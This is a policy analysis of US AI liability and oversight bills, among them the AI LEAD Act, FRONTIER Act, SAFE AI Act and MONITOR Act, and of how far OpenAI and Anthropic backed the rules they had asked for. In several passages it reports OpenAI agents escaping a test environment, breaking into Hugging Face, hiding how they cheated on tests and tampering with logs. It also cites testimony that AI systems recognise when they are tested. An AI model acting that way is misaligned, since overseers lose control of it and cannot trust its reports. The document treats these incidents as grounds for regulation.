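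## Bills that rely on lawsuits instead of licences

S. 2938 left out the right to sue that the 2023 framework had offered victims, and Hawley pursued that right in separate bills. Lawsuits appealed to him because he distrusted the companies and expected agencies to end up serving them. The injured person decides whether to sue, and the judge and jury have usually never dealt with the company before, so the relationships it had built with agency officials would not carry over to court.

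A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if Congress doesn't know which precautions work best. Hawley usually made a simpler argument about fairness. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025), he said that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and asked why AI should be different.

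But Hawley knew that a right to sue can be worth little in practice. At an AI hearing in 2024, he described a hypothetical person whose reputation was ruined by a manipulated image, and said that most people could not afford a lawsuit (*Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans' Work Products & Images*, Sen. Josh Hawley's office). Victims without the money need a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages, other victims to sue with, or a law that makes the losing company pay the legal costs.

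### What a claimant has to prove

Most American liability law comes from state courts, which developed it case by case long before AI. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to prove that it owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm), that it failed to take those steps, and that the failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, even if the company was careful.

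AI makes all of this harder to prove. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the family may be unable to find out what in the chatbot's training led to the answer. The company can blame the teenager's prompts, and the same prompts may produce a harmless answer the next day. Courts had not settled whether AI companies owed users a duty of care. In 2025 Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* pointed to two lawsuits that might clarify this, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both about teenagers who killed themselves after forming intimate relationships with chatbots.

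A company might also try to end the case early by invoking Section 230. That law protects Facebook when a user posts a false accusation, because the user provided it, but a chatbot's answer has no such outside author. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, saying that the company is largely responsible for what the model writes because it chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets its parameters (Carson, 2026).

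The wording of Section 230 supports Carson because it treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider of it. A company could reply that the user wrote the prompt, or that the model was only repeating a website. That reply is more plausible when a chatbot copies a false accusation word for word than when it invents one.

Carson still wanted Congress to settle the question, because judges had stretched Section 230 before. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a platform was immune even if it knew about specific harmful posts and left them up. Later courts extended the immunity to product design.

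### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

On 14 June 2023, four weeks after Altman first testified, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), formally the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023). The bill would stop Section 230 from blocking any civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Services would keep their protection when they removed objectionable material in good faith.

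The bill would remove a defence without creating any new duty, so claimants would still have to win under existing law. But the word "involves" is broad. If a social network used generative AI to translate a user's defamatory post, the network could lose its protection for an accusation that the user had written. That goes well beyond holding developers responsible for what their own models produce.

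Hawley planned to ask the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December, and opponents organised quickly. A coalition that included the R Street Institute (2023) wrote to Senate leaders on 11 December that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) listed other signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The industry group NetChoice complained in *Congress: Don’t Stifle AI With Lazy Legislation* that the sponsors had not examined their own definitions.

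The R Street Institute also argued, in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it started. This argument assumes that Section 230 covers generative AI. If Carson's reading is right, developers would lose very little, and the objection about ordinary platforms that add AI features is stronger.

Hawley made his request on 13 December 2023, and fellow Republican Ted Cruz objected. Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad but preferred to reform it, and he warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). He also pointed out that no committee had considered the bill. Hawley answered that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

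Cruz was right about the committee. LegiScan's *US SB1993* lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee as its only recorded action. But the committee, where Cruz was the senior Republican, had had the bill for six months, and Hawley and Blumenthal could not force a hearing. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley's next liability bill was much more ambitious. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Durbin introduced with Hawley on 29 September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A claimant would have to show that one of the following was more likely than not:

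- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm. The claimant would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
- The developer did not give adequate warnings or instructions about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen, and this caused the harm.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise that the developer had made about it, and this caused the harm.
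- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, and the defect caused the harm. Here the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had taken all possible care.

Proving that a better design existed could take expensive experts and access to the company's records. Under the bill, a claimant would not need this proof if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court could infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A product would also count as defective if it broke a safety law meant to prevent the risk in question, though obeying the law would not guarantee that the developer won. If Congress later set safety standards for frontier models, these lawsuits would therefore become easier to win.

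The bill deals with some of the costs that Hawley had worried about. Victims could sue as a group and recover their lawyers' fees, and the US attorney general or a state attorney general could also sue. Companies could not use their terms and conditions to make users give up their rights. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would start at 18. States could keep stronger protections.

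A hospital or shop that used an AI system would usually not be liable unless it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the user could have to pay in its place. This would protect victims and give customers a reason to avoid developers that could not afford a large judgment.

The bill covers far more than frontier models. Its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that helps make predictions or decisions, and it has no exemption for small companies. Vance's worry about start-ups therefore applies, since a judgment that OpenAI could easily pay might ruin a smaller developer. But most of the cost of liability, unlike that of compulsory testing, falls on companies whose products do harm.

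Critics also objected to the kinds of harm the bill covers, which include emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". Reason argued that companies would spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their tools when they could have spent it on keeping America's lead in AI. The National Law Review raised concerns about fairness and due process, because people could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

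Section 230 could still block these lawsuits. Carson told senators that a bill by Hawley and Durbin would make clear that Section 230 did not cover generative AI, but the AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. A developer could raise it as a defence, and the claimant would have to persuade the judge that the case was about a badly designed product rather than someone else's words.

The bill fits chatbots that harm children better than it fits the Hugging Face break-in. Strict liability depends on a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, so it probably would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which were part of an internal test. A claim of careless design might have applied. The bill defines claimants to include corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, so Hugging Face might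 have had to rely on state law.

PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking website, still showed the bill in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026.

### The hearing on rogue agents

The break-in gave Hawley a new example for his argument that companies should be liable. Liu reported that he said at his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September 2026, "If you break it, you pay for it." He called AI agents products and said that anyone who recklessly made one that crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank should be responsible.

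Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, thought courts could do a lot with existing law. Besides negligence, he named state product liability law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and he praised judges' ability to apply old principles to new situations. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress left the matter to the courts. He thought Congress should consider making developers strictly liable when agents injured or killed someone or damaged critical infrastructure, Liu reported. Even that rule might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which damaged a technology company's servers.

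Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the events a claimant would have to sort out. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had also spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests, and had tried to interfere with logs that would be important evidence in a lawsuit.

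Altman did not appear at the hearing to answer questions about this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. In a lawsuit, a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over records and its executives to testify under oath.

By the next day, Hawley had a new bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

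Hawley's newest bill is narrower than his slogan. "If you break it, you pay for it" describes strict liability, while recklessness usually means that someone knew about a serious risk and ignored it. OpenAI could point out that it had installed controls to keep its agents off the internet, and might win even though the controls failed. Ohm's proposal and the AI LEAD Act were both tougher on this point.

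### Paying after the harm

The main objection to all these bills is that a lawsuit comes after the harm. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, the damages might be more than any company could pay, and in the worst case no one would survive to sue.

Supporters can reply that the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It would reduce the expected damage by $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But if the rules on proof were so strict that victims could prove their case only 40% of the time, the precaution would save the company just $40 million, less than its price.

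The incentive also weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what a company can pay. A company with only $2 billion to lose would save $20 million by taking the same precaution, even if victims always won. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than even a leading developer could pay. An executive who expects a disaster to destroy the company anyway has little reason to fear lawsuits.

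Lawsuits over smaller accidents could still prevent larger ones if both had the same cause. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "warning shots", and a company that had to pay damages for one would have a reason to fix the fault behind it. A court could also order the company to stop, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was seeking such an order against OpenAI rather than damages.

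Relying on lawsuits only works if people notice the smaller accidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that they would. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he warned that AI systems increasingly recognised when people were testing them and might become good enough at hacking to hide their misbehaviour. He wanted the government to act beforehand by requiring much more transparency and moving computing power away from automating AI research. He suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might cut the share they used for AI research and development from around half to 10%. The SAFE AI Act, a later discussion draft, would combine liability with government oversight before release.

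Insurance could make companies pay before anything went wrong. Carson proposed compulsory liability insurance that would depend on how capable and risky a system was. If an insurer put the chance of a $1 billion claim at 1% a year, it would charge at least $10 million a year, and a developer that halved the risk could expect to pay about half as much. The insurance could also pay victims if the developer went bankrupt.

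Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for an AI catastrophe. They also limit how much they will pay, so the largest losses would remain uncovered. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, but caps what they owe.

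Neither S. 1993 nor the AI LEAD Act would require insurance. If Congress added that requirement, someone would have to decide how much cover each developer needed and check that the developer had bought it. Carson's plan would also have agencies set liability standards for different categories of risk, so it would rely on regulators, which Hawley hoped to avoid.

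## Other federal bills: testing, audits and the power to stop a model

Under a right to sue, courts get involved only after an AI system has done damage. Other lawmakers wanted officials or auditors to examine models earlier, and their bills differ mainly in what the examiners could do about a model they thought dangerous. The mildest would have let companies certify themselves, while the strongest would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Department limit how quickly a developer's models improve.

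### Companies that certify themselves

John Thune, who later became the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) in November 2023. The bill covered AI systems based on how organisations used them. An organisation that relied on AI for decisions about housing, jobs or credit would have to send the Commerce Department a report on the system. For the riskiest uses, such as running critical infrastructure, an organisation would also have to assess the dangers and certify that it met the department's standards.

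Organisations would certify themselves, so they could put a system into use without outside approval. The department could penalise violations afterwards. The bill had no clause overriding state law. Because it focused on uses, it was much closer to what IBM had asked for than to the licence Altman had proposed, and it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 in July 2024, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote by the full Senate. By September 2026, Thune and Klobuchar were working on a different bill, and Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

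### The FRONTIER Act, from draft to bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The plan would explain how the company judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

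The companies would also have to hire "independent verification organizations", private assessors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and standards. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the assessors would examine each large developer twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asked. They would check whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its precautions were good enough.

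In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called that a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked that the draft addressed loss of control but thought it was too weak to justify overriding the states.

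Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the draft's revenue threshold with three levels of duties:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to, must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also tell the government about serious incidents.
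- A company that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must also register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period must also hire a licensed assessor, which would monitor it continuously and report at least every six months.

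An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its own safety plan, while an assessor would judge continuously whether the plan was adequate. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, praised this approach for covering only a handful of companies and leaving start-ups alone. Counting spending also addresses the weakness of thresholds based on revenue alone, but the bill requires both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $15 billion over three years while selling almost nothing would stay at the lowest level. If it didn't release its models, it would have no releases to report on, and its main duty would be to report incidents. That's an odd result for a bill about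 catastrophic risk, since a company with no customers could still lose control of a model.

The computing threshold has a similar problem. The bill would let a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, raise it, but only Congress could lower it. Altman had warned in 2023 that such a threshold might need to come down.

### Who would judge the risk

An assessor under H.R. 9925 would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a company expects $300 billion in benefits from a model that might cause $20 trillion in damage. If the assessor puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected damage is $200 billion and the model passes, but at 2% the expected damage is $400 billion and it fails. Real assessments would be difficult because nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% chance of catastrophe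 from a 2% chance.

The company would choose and pay its assessor, which would give the assessor a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require licence applicants to show that they were independent of the AI industry. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

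The think tank FAI expects competition among assessors to help, because no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent. This is a good reason to expect quick and competent assessments, but a weaker reason to expect strict ones, since a developer might also avoid an assessor known for finding problems. The threat of losing its licence would have to outweigh an assessor's wish to keep a customer who might be worth millions of dollars a year.

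Lawsuits would put little pressure on licensed assessors, because the bill protects them from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Someone who suffered serious injury could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. Without this protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. Hawley takes the opposite approach and relies on the courts.

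### The emergency power

Under H.R. 9925, developers would not need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could order the suspension or restriction of one that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training and internal use as well as release. The post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the proposal a "visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power.

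According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The secretary could then issue a 45-day provisional order, but would usually have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

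The same section would also bar federal officials other than the commerce secretary from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who wanted to act on those grounds would have to go through the secretary. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but the decision would depend on one cabinet member's judgement.

The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it. As one of the largest developers, OpenAI would also have had an assessor watching its internal use of models. It is less clear whether the secretary could have suspended the agents. The break-in probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something much worse.

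The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for assessors, and the largest companies would have a year to hire one after the first suitable assessor received its licence. If the under secretary used all 180 days, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law, even if the first licence came immediately after the rules.

H.R. 9925 would override fewer state laws than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors named California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. But the bill would apparently leave in place a California law on disclosing training data that Trahan's office said the June draft would override.

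### Did H.R. 9925 pass committee?

The bill probably did not advance beyond committee referral. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

The doubt comes from *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), which reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Its subheading mentions a measure on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but does not identify it as one of the 11. The House Science Committee advanced ten AI bills in a series of votes in June, before H.R. 9925 existed.

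Those ten bills show what House members of both parties could already agree on. The committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would strengthen federal work on AI risks. Members had first added the study of automated AI research to CAISI's tasks. The committee also voted 29–0 for a programme to collect reports of flaws in AI systems. But that programme and the committee's new guidelines for documenting models would be voluntary, and none of the ten bills would force a frontier developer to accept an audit.

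### Trahan's revision

Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte was no longer formally part of it, though Trahan was still talking to him. The new version kept the licensed assessors and a government power to block dangerous models, but it would no longer override stronger state laws. That change may explain why the bill lost Obernolte, its Republican leader, since he had presented the June draft as a step towards a clear federal framework.

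The revised bill came closer to what ARI and its allies had requested in September, because it included independent assessments and let states go further than Congress. But Hashim and colleagues found that it contained none of the binding federal safety standards the groups also wanted, and judged it the least prescriptive of the three major proposals before Congress in early December.

### Cantwell's audit before release

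Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed binding standards on 7 October. Under her framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, would set safety requirements for models that could cause catastrophic harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) states that no such model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets those requirements.

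Cantwell's plan would go further than H.R. 9925 by making a company wait for the audit before releasing a model. H.R. 9925 would let the company release it unless the secretary stepped in. Cantwell also wanted separate standards for open-source models, which would give their developers clearer guidance and reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Government experts and outside groups would share the testing. For example, a Democratic committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that officials with national security expertise might test whether a model could design a biological weapon, while an outside group might test whether agents deceived their operators. This division is sensible because the knowledge needed for weapons tests is often secret and few private testers have it.

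The framework had no legal text, and the aide said that discussions would settle how to enforce it. It was therefore unclear whether a company that skipped the audit would face a small fine or prosecution. The framework was still a large change for Cantwell, who earlier in 2026 had co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that directed CAISI to develop voluntary testing standards.

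### Licensing returns

More than two years earlier, in April 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and two other senators had proposed a federal licence in a framework on extreme risks from AI. A developer would need the licence before releasing a very powerful model. Officials would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against helping people create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

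Under that narrow test, an official could not have refused a model over its political bias or its effect on jobs, which would have addressed one common criticism of licensing. But the test also left out loss of control, which became the central worry of 2026.

The senators introduced S. 5616, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, in December 2024. The bill would have put the office in the Commerce Department, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It lapsed when the Congress ended within weeks. Romney retired at the same time, so the proposal lost its leading Republican.

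Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived the idea of licensing in the MONITOR Act in early December 2026. Independent verification organisations would evaluate advanced models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Like Trahan's revision, the bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

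Requiring approval before release changes who is harmed by a slow review. Suppose officials need four months to decide whether a model is dangerous. Under H.R. 9925, the company could sell it during those months unless the secretary found enough evidence for an emergency order. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait. Waiting is better if the model is dangerous but needlessly delays a safe one, so a short deadline and well-staffed reviewers matter much more when a licence is required.

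### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power of all. Its House sponsors were Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues called it the strongest of the three new proposals and the only bipartisan one.

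Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Each model would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Schiff and Trahan would leave the testing to licensed private organisations. Having officials do the testing avoids relying on assessors whose income depends on the companies. But the government would need to hire people with rare skills whom the companies could pay far more, and officials who hoped to work for a company later might not want to offend it.

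Testing before internal use is an important addition because a licence that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Before OpenAI's agents started, on-site evaluators might at least have asked whether the controls on internet access were strong enough.

The draft also addresses the pace of development, which no earlier bill had done directly. It would let CAISI make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models improve, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues took to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research.

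If a company had to state that its next model would use at most three times as much computing power as its last, officials could check that fairly easily. But researchers might find a method that got ten times as much out of each operation. A limit on capabilities would account for such advances, if everyone could agree on how to measure them. The wording also seems to let the company propose the limit, so a lot would depend on whether CAISI could reject a generous one.

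The draft's liability clause would make developers responsible when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face break-in, since Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI had not intended the attack. The clause fits the case better than the AI LEAD Act does because it doesn't depend on whether the developer had sold a product.

Hashim and colleagues thought the draft's biggest problem was that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, those measures would have started in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei had feared a disaster. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but would have to do so without the standards and evaluators that would normally provide the evidence for them.

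The proposal would let states adopt stricter rules. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican, also welcomed the room it left for Utah and other states.

### How much came from the executives

Most of what Altman and Amodei requested in 2023 appears in some form in these bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year, and the MONITOR Act includes licensing. Altman wanted companies to publish test results, and H.R. 9925 requires reports on new models. Both men asked for audits or outside testing, which appear in nearly every bill after S. 3312.

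Such similarities are weak evidence that lawmakers took the provisions from the executives. The United States licensed reactors and medicines and audited banks long before the executives gave their warnings, so lawmakers could have drawn on those rules instead. The evidence would be stronger if a sponsor had credited an executive or a bill had copied a company's wording.

State law is the best-documented source for the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, compared the draft's definitions with those in the state laws and found a few notable differences. For example, the state laws required the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, but the draft did not. H.R. 9925 then adopted the single-incident rule. Anthropic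 may have influenced the federal bill indirectly by supporting California's law, but so may everyone else who worked on the state laws.

FAI traces the idea of licensed private assessors to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023. The government would set goals for AI safety, and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. This proposal is closer to the idea of licensed private assessors than anything in Altman's testimony a month later. Someone at an AI company therefore helped develop the idea, but that does not show that Trahan or Obernolte got it from Hadfield and Clark.

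Schiff comes closest to acknowledging the executives' influence. On 12 September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators continuing access to companies. The next day, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that lawmakers should heed experts and industry executives. He was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" and called independent monitors inside them one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act follows that suggestion more closely than Schiff's own bill does, though its evaluators would be government employees.

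The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth resemble both Amodei's call to pace the frontier and what AI companies' employees requested in their joint statement in July. The sponsors cited neither when they explained their outline. Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer pointed to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts".

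Supporters of H.R. 9925 had used the same kind of evidence in July. A statement in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The bill's June draft already included audits, but the break-out gave the sponsors a new argument for them.

Outside groups also shaped the text between June and July. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft. In a collection of reactions at Capitol Releases, Purser credited the July draft's improvement to "substantial engagement and feedback" and praised its narrower override of state laws and its strong auditing provisions.

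The sponsors also added provisions that the executives had not requested in 2023, including fines of up to $10 million a day and liability for what models do to third parties. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill circulated by Anthropic to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The executives therefore seem to have helped put testing and audits on the agenda rather than to have written these bills.

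The table runs roughly from the least government power to the most, with each proposal's progress as of 6 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or assesses | Who could stop a release | State law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (Thune–Klobuchar, 2023) | Organisations using AI for high-risk purposes | The organisations themselves | No approval needed in advance | No override | Passed committee in 2024; lapsed in January 2025 |
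| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed private assessors | No licence needed for release | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with duties rising with revenue and spending | Outside auditors; licensed assessors for the largest companies | Commerce secretary, by temporary emergency order | Override on transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee, with no vote on record |
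| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Licensed private assessors | The government, if a model is dangerous | Stronger laws survive | No Republican co-leader |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Government and independent experts | No release before a successful audit; enforcement undecided | Not among its six principles | No legal text |
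| Romney–Reed proposal (2024) | Developers of very powerful models | Federal officials | Federal officials, by refusing a licence | Not part of the 2024 framework | S. 5616 lapsed in January 2025 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Licensed private assessors | The government, by withholding approval | Stronger laws survive | New in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, 2026) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary | Stronger laws survive | Discussion draft |

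## Whether the companies backed the rules they had asked for

After 2022, the companies had several chances to back specific rules in Europe, the US states and Washington. OpenAI usually opposed binding rules or tried to weaken them. Anthropic supported more of them, though often after lawmakers had weakened them, and its own draft for Congress was weaker than a bill already before the House.

### OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act

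The European Union was still writing its AI Act when Altman testified in May 2023. The draft put the heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, who would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The version that the European Parliament adopted that month gave developers of general-purpose models separate, lighter duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was at most one influence among several.

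OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman testified, so sending it did not break a promise to the Senate. Altman's remarks in London on 24 May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his testimony. Eight days after telling senators he supported a licensing agency, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

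Altman could defend both positions, because he wanted licences only for future systems, whereas the European rules would apply to products already on sale. But OpenAI argued in its paper that the risk lay in how customers used a model, which was close to IBM's argument against the licence Altman supported. The two views are consistent only if the licensing threshold is set above whatever OpenAI is currently selling.

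OpenAI was more cooperative once the AI Act was law. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but it still had to obey the Act.

### SB 1047 in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, included much of what Altman and Amodei had asked for, but not a licence. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a disaster such as mass casualties, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

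OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Wiener answered that Kwon's letter contained no criticism of any of the bill's provisions. He also pointed out that leaving California would not help a company, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

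In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. Its main request, quoted in a comment on the critical LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, was to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance which precautions they should take. A year earlier Amodei had asked Congress for a testing and auditing regime, which is meant to find problems before they cause harm.

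Lawmakers accepted several of Anthropic's changes. They narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred and dropped a plan for a new regulator. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

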